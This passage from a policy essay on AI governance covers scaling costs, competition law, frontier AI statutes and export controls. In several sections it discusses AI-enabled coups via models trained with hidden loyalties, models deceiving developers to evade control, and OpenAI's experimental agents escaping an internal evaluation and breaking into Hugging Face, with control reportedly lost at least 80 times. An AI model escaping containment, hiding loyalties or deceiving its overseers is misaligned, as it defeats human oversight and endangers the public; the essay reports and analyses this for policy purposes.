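N is the number of adjustable weights in the model, D is the amount of training text, A and B are constants, and L₀ is the error that remains at any scale because language is partly unpredictable. The small exponents mean returns diminish quickly. Doubling the number of weights removes about 21% of the first term, and doubling the text removes about 18% of the second. Halving both terms takes roughly 8 times as many weights and 12 times as much text. Training computation grows with the product of the two, so it rises about ninetyfold. A clever laboratory with little money cannot easily make up that difference, and Kasy notes that the race for scale has crowded out university research.

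The formula covers only pre-training. Kasy expected the shortage of new text to limit progress, but models have kept improving quickly through post-training and extra computation on each answer. His forecast therefore looks too cautious, but the argument about concentration still holds because both methods also need a lot of computing power.

Kasy also shows that data externalities persist even under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published results of an analysis reveal almost nothing about whether any particular person's data was included. A health insurer that gave volunteers this guarantee could still learn from their records which public facts predict a disease, then deny coverage to anyone who fits the pattern, including the volunteers.

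Kasy cites Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as evidence that owners put their own values into models. Grok produced far-right and antisemitic posts in 2025, and the company blamed the worst episode on a faulty update. If that is true, the posts are weak evidence of what the owner wanted, but they do show how much a few people can change overnight what a chatbot tells its users.

### Could AI help a small group seize power?

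Some AI safety researchers worry about a more extreme use of power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let one person or a small group take control of a country. Anyone who tries this today needs many others to cooperate, and they can refuse. The coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters might not need people who could refuse.

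The researchers describe several ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could order military systems that obey only the head of state. Someone at an AI developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would then spread to every army and ministry that used the model. Or a company's leaders could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for strategy, weapons design or hacking before anyone else had an equivalent. The plotters could be executives as easily as generals, so the argument concerns both companies and governments.

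People who treat data and AI as sources of power want to limit what developers and governments may do. They propose rules against AI systems assisting a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest capabilities for several parties. These remedies don't rely on individual lawsuits, because by the time someone could sue, the courts might no longer be independent.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* links such coups to the fear that AI systems will take power for themselves. People who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it with the task and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. A system whose goals differed from theirs would then have a good opportunity to pursue its own.

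Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the case rests on reasoning about future capabilities. It also assumes that one group can get a long enough lead over everyone else, which depends on how concentrated frontier AI is.

### Spending, cloud computing and open-weight models

Few organisations can raise the money that the race for scale requires. According to Kasy, OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by July 2025 and had spent much of it on computing power.

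Finished models are easier to obtain because some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. This weakens Kasy's argument in one respect. A hospital that downloads a model can adapt it to its own purposes, and the developer cannot later withdraw it or change its objective. But the hospital still needs chips to run it, and it will often rent them from a cloud provider. In the first quarter of 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 28% of the global cloud market, Microsoft's Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%, according to Statista figures in UA.News' *EU may designate Amazon and Microsoft cloud services as gatekeepers*. Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else and has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic.

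Heavy spending is ambiguous evidence of market power too. Companies that spend this much to keep up with one another are competing hard, and a secure monopolist would have less reason to spend so heavily. But any newcomer that wants to own its computing power has to raise comparable sums.

Downloadable models ease the worry about coups only if they trail the best closed models by too little time for anyone to exploit the lead. Developers may keep stronger models for themselves, so the real gap could be longer than the gap between public models. It could also widen if companies stopped publishing their models' weights.

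### Competition law and the Digital Markets Act

EU competition law allows a company to be dominant as long as it doesn't abuse its position. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) describes two investigations into possible abuse that concern AI. One examines how Google uses online content for AI. Copyright law lets European publishers reserve their work, but that right is of little use to a publisher that fears losing its place in Google's search results by exercising it. The other concerns a Meta policy that stops AI providers from reaching people through WhatsApp. In April 2026 the Commission sent Meta a new list of charges and considered a temporary order to let rival assistants back in while the case continues.

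Cases like these can take a decade, which is why the EU passed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in 2022. It sets duties in advance for "gatekeepers", large companies that businesses depend on to reach their customers. By April 2026 the European Commission had designated seven, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Generative AI is not on the act's list of services, and the Commission decided in its 2026 review not to propose any change. But it may still classify some AI services as virtual assistants, which are already on the list, according to its *DMA Review*.

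The duties already reach AI in other ways. Gatekeepers need consent before they combine a person's data from different services, and the Commission has raised this rule with gatekeepers that train AI models. Germany's competition authority imposed a similar rule on Facebook in 2019, and Pistor predicted that the company would get round it by rewording its consent form. The Commission reports that a significant share of users now refuse consent, which suggests the prediction was too pessimistic, although the Commission is assessing its own law.

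On 16 July 2026 the Commission told Google in detail how to meet two other duties. Google must share anonymised search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that offer search, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. It must also give rival AI services access to eleven features of Android, its phone operating system. The search data duty starts in January 2027 and the Android duty in July 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *European Commission imposes new binding rules on Google* (2026). But Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that five of the Android features now require a certificate under a scheme that Google runs. The Commission's draft had denied Google that discretion.

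The Commission also wants to extend the act to cloud computing. In June 2026 it reached a preliminary view that AWS and Azure are gatekeepers. If it confirms that view, the companies would have six months to comply with duties that include making it easier for customers to leave. The final decision was still pending in early December, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change*.

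### Merger review and break-ups

Merger review lets an authority act before a company gains power through an acquisition. In September 2026 Nvidia announced it would buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia says the platform will keep working with other chip makers and cloud companies. The inquiry may not lead to a lawsuit.

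The department is also examining a 2025 deal in which Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its engineers. Such a deal can give a company many of the benefits of a takeover without it having to buy the other company. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that investigators have asked whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Asked about the inquiry, the department's spokesperson said the department would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", an aim that could conflict with restraining the companies building it.

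Structural separation goes furthest, because it stops a company from owning two businesses whose interests conflict. Pistor's example is India, which barred online marketplaces from selling their own products in competition with their sellers. The AI equivalent might separate cloud companies from model developers, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to firms whose models compete with their own. No authority has ordered such a separation. In September 2025, the judge in the American case over Google's search monopoly refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, but restricted its exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini AI app, and ordered Google to share some search data.

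### Can regulators measure power?

A law against excessive power has to define how much is excessive, and the usual measures work badly for data and AI. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that neither AWS nor Azure met the act's numerical thresholds for users and revenue. One threshold is 45 million monthly users, which suits a social network better than a service that mostly sells to businesses. The Commission designated them as gatekeepers based on a broader judgement about their importance.

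Market shares have a similar problem. To measure concentration, competition authorities often add up the squares of all the shares in a market. For the three largest cloud companies the sum is 28² + 21² + 14² = 1,421, and smaller providers would probably add about another 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so cloud computing is below the threshold. But if one company sold 70% of AI chips, the AI chip market would score at least 4,900. The result therefore depends heavily on which market the authority chooses to measure.

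Defenders of the framing reply that regulators can assess a company's power by asking whether its customers could leave, whether it can impose terms on them, and whether rivals need its permission to operate. Courts have judged dominance in roughly this way for decades, and a company can challenge the finding. These assessments take time, though. The Commission opened its cloud investigations in November 2025 and had not finished them a year later. AWS and Microsoft dispute that the market lacks competition.

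The power to seize a state is even harder to measure, because market statistics would not reveal a hidden loyalty in a model. Davidson and colleagues therefore rely on audits and transparency rather than thresholds.

### What does a break-up do for the person harmed?

If a court split the company that sells the epilepsy software in two, applicants would face two companies guessing at their illnesses. Competition might make the guesses cheaper and more accurate, which is the opposite of what applicants want. People can sue for damages under competition law, but mostly for inflated prices or lost business.

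Pistor makes much the same objection from within the power framing, arguing that the targets of predictions don't necessarily gain when more companies compete to make them, and that small companies can exploit data as well as large ones. The right to move data to another platform doesn't help much either, because the first company may keep using what it has already learned. She thinks the remedy for power is accountability to the people who produced the data.

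She proposes a public trust modelled on the Depository Trust Company, an American institution that formally holds shares on behalf of investors. The trust would own the database, collect a share of the earnings for the people who supplied the data, and vote on how companies could use it. Insurance applicants who supplied nothing would have no vote. Kasy would give a say to everyone a system affects, for instance through panels chosen by lot like juries, so the applicants could help decide whether an insurer may pursue that objective at all.

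Competition remedies can still be useful. Someone who can switch to another AI assistant is less exposed to one company's choices, and these remedies also help people who would never complain. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches of the DMA. But both the remedies and the collective actions protect users of gatekeepers' services, and an applicant whose letter the insurer scanned may not be one.

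### Would more competition make AI more dangerous?

Breaking up large developers could also make them less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that race to build the first very powerful AI and can move faster by neglecting safety. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks improves a team's chance of winning more than skill does. A developer with a year's lead can spend six months on safety tests and still finish first. If a court split it into two equal companies, either could fall behind the other by pausing for a month.

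This is a good argument against splitting a laboratory in two, but it does not apply to every structural remedy. Separating Google's cloud business from its AI laboratory would leave the number of laboratories unchanged. Sharing search data or opening Android helps rivals catch up, though, and a smaller lead leaves less time for caution. Merging developers to ease competitive pressure would create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together, a request the Trump administration dismisses as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

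Tucker (2025), in *To Have Democracy, We Must Contest Data*, wants caps on how much of some kinds of data any company or government may gather, whether or not it calls its products AI. She also wants to stop hospitals, schools and the media from becoming fundamentally dependent on companies' data products, because a government that cannot run its services without a company will struggle to enforce any law against it. A cap that applied equally to everyone would slow all the competitors under it without favouring the least careful, but it would bind only companies within reach of the governments that adopted it. Tucker also accepts that some products people now rely on might disappear.

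## Which framings do today's frontier AI laws use?

No frontier AI law yet sets the limits Tucker wants on how much data or computing power one company may control. Legislators wrote the existing statutes mainly to prevent disasters by making developers publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. California and New York have passed laws of this kind, and the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models overlaps with them. The US federal government has no statute on frontier models, but in June 2026 it used export controls to force two of them off the market.

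### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). That count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pre-training, but not the computation a model uses on each answer, which o1-mini relied on to outperform larger models.

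Most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. This revenue test partly matches Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate firms instead of models.

A catastrophic risk, under the act, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

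- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people could get elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

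Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set danger thresholds, reduce risks, use outside assessors and protect the model's weights from theft. They choose the thresholds themselves, but it is illegal for them to break their own framework or mislead people about following it. Every frontier developer must also publish a report with each new model. Smaller developers have to report little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, while large ones must summarise their risk assessments. Developers may redact trade secrets.

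Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the public will get an anonymised annual summary of incidents, starting in 2027.

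Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so the act sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature first passed a tougher bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and the legislature agreed to change it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to competing pressure from technology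 companies and from sponsors who wanted stronger rules. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, but differs in supervision. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must pay for its work and file a statement every two years that lists, for privately held companies, everyone with a stake of 5% or more.

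Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The act rules out lawsuits by private parties over breaches, and it has no whistleblower section.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

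Providers of nearly all general-purpose models must document each model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

The Act defines systemic risk by the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, because many people use the model or because the model could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception.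 The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because many businesses use it.

Providers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation, explains how to meet these obligations. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

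Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Before release, they send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. If a model's involvement leads to one person's death, the signatory must report it within ten days, whereas American law would usually not require a report.

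The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to restrict or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The June 2026 order and the export controls

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. Developers can offer the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licence and creates no legally enforceable rights. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that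 the order could not have imposed a licence anyway, because it relies on no statute that would allow one.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

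The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*.

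Export control law regulates goods, and its use here depended on classification, as the collage comparison does in copyright. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the problem. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it only if the technology is "released". Someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department's best reply is probably that a rival could copy the model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules still do not treat giving a foreigner the program as this kind of export.

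Rozenshtein suggests another route, in which a dangerous answer might itself be controlled technology. But the letter targeted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. It also cited a rule on military intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality.

The episode changed what "voluntary" meant for other developers. On 26 June OpenAI said it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The broad launch came only after the administration approved it in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, reports that officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. AEI, a conservative institute, also describes an "ad hoc licensing regime". *What Should Be Done* (2026),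 from the Foundation for American Innovation, predicted such a regime when Trump signed the order.

### The four questions applied

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | EU general-purpose model rules | US federal measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10^25 operations or by designation | Order: models that pass a classified cyber test. Export controls: companies that Commerce notifies |
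| What counts as harm? | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion damage, in one incident | Same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Cyberattack capability; threats to national security |
| Main duties | Follow a published framework; report incidents in 15 days | Same, but 72 hours; disclose owners | Test and reduce risks; report incidents; copyright policy; training summary | Voluntary early access; a licence for controlled exports |
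| Who gets the information? | Public, with redactions; Office of Emergency Services | Public, with redactions; financial regulator | AI Office; companies building on the model; public for training summary | Federal agencies |
| Who enforces? | Attorney general | Attorney general; financial regulator for owner statements | European Commission | Commerce and Justice departments |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of revenue or €15 million | Order: none. Wilful export breach: $1 million and 20 years in prison |
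| Can an injured person sue under it? | No | No | No | No |

In all four regimes, a public authority holds the claim against the developer, and the remedy is a fine paid to the state or a restriction on the model. The regimes differ most in the harms they recognise, and even the two American approaches recognise different ones. SB 53 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not expert help that a model gives a human hacker. The federal government's stated reason for acting against Fable, the most drastic federal action so far, was that kind of help, which appears to fall outside California's definition of a catastrophe.

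### Pieces from the other framings

Each regime also contains parts that make little sense if preventing catastrophe is the only aim. SB 53 gives an individual right to one group, employees who work on safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the act to the authorities, and they can sue if it does. An employee who shows that the report contributed to their dismissal wins unless the company has clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees who win can recover their lawyers' fees. SB 53 does not protect a salesperson who overhears something alarming, although California's general whistleblower law may.

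The same act plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to give researchers and others access to computing power that only large companies can now afford. This fits the power framing because it would spread the resource that Kasy thinks determines who sets AI's objectives. A consortium with members from universities, labour organisations and public interest groups would design the cluster, but that part of the act takes effect only once the legislature funds it. New York's ownership statements also reflect the power framing. They will give the state the same information about who owns AI developers that bank supervisors routinely require from banks.

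The EU mixes in more of the commodity framing. Its duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, as they do for a toy or a lift, and the copyright policy protects owners of creative work. Signatories to the code promise to respect machine-readable reservations of rights, to take complaints from rightsholders, and not to collect text from websites that authorities recognise as persistently infringing copyright. The last promise would have been relevant to Anthropic's downloads from LibGen.

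The training summary helps both owners and data subjects. The Commission's template makes large providers list the top 10% of the websites they copied from, by amount of content. The woman who wrote about epilepsy could find out whether her forum was among a developer's larger sources, though not whether her own posts were included. She would then have some idea of whom to write to if she wanted to reserve her copyright or object under the GDPR.

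The federal order does more than any of the statutes to determine who gets a powerful model first. Officials help choose the trusted partners, and the order directs them to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But it leaves the choice to officials and gives no one a way to challenge their decisions.

### Harms below the threshold

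The American definitions miss a great deal of serious harm. A chatbot whose design contributes to 400 suicides over two years has not caused a catastrophe under them, because the deaths did not happen in a single incident. The epilepsy tool's overcharging of 200,000 people does not count either, because it damages no property. If criminals use a model to break into 1,000 companies one after another and each loses $2 million, the losses total $2 billion, but if each break-in counts as a separate incident, none comes near $1 billion. If the criminals direct the attacks themselves, the definition does not apply however the break-ins are counted.

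The EU's wording could cover all three cases, since it mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole and sets no minimum number of deaths. But the code focuses mostly on its four named risks, and the AI Office has only been able to impose fines for a few months, so it is too early to know how broadly the wording will be applied.

### Models that only the developer uses

A developer can use a new model for months to write code or do research before anyone outside has access to it. During that time the model may be more capable than anything on sale, and a failure could still affect outsiders if the model has internet access.

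California requires a large developer's framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, but it writes them itself and can choose a different reasonable schedule. The office has no right to test the model and cannot order the developer to stop. New York is slightly stricter because its office must agree to any schedule other than quarterly.

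The incident reporting rules also have a gap. Both state laws require developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, or if harm from a catastrophic risk follows. It is therefore unclear whether a developer would have to report an incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

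In the EU, the chapter mostly exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. It also does not cover a model used only for the provider's internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service and do not affect anyone's rights. The AI Office may still learn of such a model early, because providers must notify the Commission once they know a model will cross the threshold, and signatories to the code assess risks throughout development. The US order concerns access before release, so a developer that keeps a model to itself has no reason to take part.

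After this year's failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said that voluntary reports had not been enough. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate serious incidents, and "greater visibility into internal deployments".

### People with no claim, and capability without an owner's limit

Someone hurt in a catastrophe would get no compensation under these laws, because the fines go to the state. Both state acts preserve claims under other laws, so the victim could still sue for negligence or over a defective product. If a developer skipped a safeguard it had promised in its published framework, the broken promise might help as evidence. But the victim would first have to learn about the failure, and the incident reports are confidential.

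The laws also barely address who may hold a model that could do this much damage. The catastrophic-risk definition covers models that evade control. A model that obeyed a company's leaders while they tried to seize power, as in the scenarios of Davidson and colleagues, would not meet it unless the model also did something else the definition covers, such as helping to build a nuclear weapon or committing violence without human oversight. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. No regime in the table requires developers to check models for hidden loyalties.

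Government control raises the same worry. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that, before an election, secretly names one party's national committee as a trusted partner and leaves out the other's. No one has shown that this happened, but misuse would be hard for outsiders to detect because the framework is unpublished and the export control statute exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual court challenges to federal agencies. The center accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to grant that power openly, with disclosure and judicial review. Only days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a power to block dangerous releases, with safeguards against political favouritism.

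Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that such a switch probably won't work for long, because Chinese laboratories released capable open-weight models the same week. It describes the ban mainly as "a new instrument of state power". A delay can still help if defenders use it to fix their software, which was part of the order's purpose.

### The case for narrow laws

Supporters of narrow laws can accept most of these gaps and argue that other laws should fill them. A single statute covering discrimination, privacy, chatbots and bioweapons would take years to negotiate. California's governor vetoed the state's first frontier safety bill. In May 2026, after lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with one based on notices. The state laws on catastrophic risk survived partly because they required less.

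The triggers in frontier AI laws are also easy to apply. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use and how much revenue it had last year, whereas the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act must work out what an "acceptable" risk is. Few companies reach the thresholds. The California legislature found that small firms behind the frontier should not carry the burden, but it also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions each year.

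The strongest reason for acting early is that liability is a weak deterrent against disasters too large for a developer to pay for. Rules set in advance are therefore most useful for preventing such disasters, while courts are better suited to ordinary injuries, which a company can afford to compensate. But this division depends on people with smaller claims being able to go to court, and for many of the harms described earlier they cannot.

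The penalties are weaker. A $1 million fine would not change the plans of a company that spends billions on one model, so the state laws rely on publicity, employees and the fear of worse regulation to make developers honest. Clear triggers also become less useful if models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations become dangerous, which better training methods make more likely.

### Will federal law replace the state laws?

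Congress can override state law, which is known as pre-emption, but it has not done so for AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws that conflict with it. The privacy group EPIC responded that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Political pressure has worked better than legal arguments.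 A Utah bill similar to SB 53 passed a House committee unanimously, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), its upper tiers depend partly on how much a company spends on AI development, which is similar to what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. Developers that spend at least $10 billion over three years and have revenue above $5 billion would have to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records. Unlike the state laws, the bill includes help with cyber weapons as a possible cause of catastrophe.

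It would also address the gap on internal use by letting the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, which would make a repeat of the June letter harder to justify. People harmed by a model would still have no claim under the bill.

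The July version barred states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It was therefore aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a related Illinois law, SB 315. Trahan's 19 November revision would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

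Industry wants a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state rules cost small companies most and could drive some services out of stricter states. This argument is stronger against the many state laws on chatbots and age checks than against SB 53, which does not apply to small companies. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states. He also opposes an earlier House proposal to freeze state rules for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

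Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but their 56 senators are four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump can veto what they pass. Unless the two parties agree, developers will have to comply with both California's and New York's laws. A company that discovers a serious incident will have 72 hours to report it to New York and 15 days to report it to California.

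## Where do accountability, rights and limits on power conflict?

A developer that reports a serious incident on time has met its reporting duty in both states, but anyone harmed by the incident needs another law to get a remedy. Whether one exists depends largely on how lawmakers have framed the issue.

The table covers three cases. In the first, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of an internal evaluation in July 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI over this on 16 November. In the second, a developer trains a model on an author's book. In the third, a model infers that someone has an illness, using patterns it learned from other people's data. Some entries describe law in force, and others describe what supporters of a framing propose.

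| Case and framing | Who has a claim? | Against whom? | For what remedy? | What is left over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Break-in:** commodity | Hugging Face, as owner of the servers | OpenAI | Damages for its losses | People who lost no property but face the same danger |
| **Break-in:** rights | People whose personal data the agents reached | OpenAI, or whoever failed to secure the data | Compensation, where privacy law allows it | People who never learn that agents saw their data |
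| **Break-in:** power | California, for the public | OpenAI | Court-ordered changes, penalties, loss of profits | Other developers' testing |
| **Book:** commodity | The copyright owner | The developer | Payment for pirated copies, as in the Anthropic settlement | Books bought lawfully; authors who don't own the copyright |
| **Book:** rights | An author in the EU, for personal data in the book | The developer | Objection, erasure | Lost income; what the model has already learned |
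| **Book:** power | A competition authority, for publishers in general | A company that controls access to readers | An end to unfair terms for using their work | Payment to the author |
| **Illness:** commodity | Usually nobody, because the person sold nothing | Nobody | None | The whole harm |
| **Illness:** rights | The person, in the EU | Whoever uses the inference, such as an insurer | An explanation, compensation, sometimes a human decision | Training on other people's data |
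| **Illness:** power | Everyone exposed to the inference, through a public body | The insurer and the developer | Limits on what they may infer | Most of it, since such limits are largely proposals |

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community, and the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits illegal, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither law was written for AI. In his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and told the public that strict controls were in place.

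The suit uses more than one framing. It calls the models "a dangerous product" and accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers, both in the language of the commodity framing. The nuisance claim requires neither a customer nor a data subject, which fits a case where anyone with an internet-connected computer is at risk.

California wants court orders, the return of money gained through unfair practices, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents at least 80 times during testing. If a court counted each occasion as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. The total could be much larger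 if the court counted every person OpenAI had misled, but on the smaller count, the order to change its testing would matter far more than the money.

The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. The company also points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Its complaint has some merit as a criticism of suing one company, because an order against OpenAI would not bind the others. It is weaker as a defence, because other laboratories facing the same challenge would not excuse any wrongdoing by OpenAI. No court has ruled on the claims.

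European law might have more trouble with the same break-in, since the AI Act mostly leaves out models that are not yet on the market. Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer, finds that the EU's Digital Services Act would do little to fill the gap. It requires large platforms and search engines to reduce certain risks, but it has limited application to models outside their services. California's old, general laws therefore seem to fit the break-in better than the new, detailed AI Act.

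### Harm from companies that follow the rules

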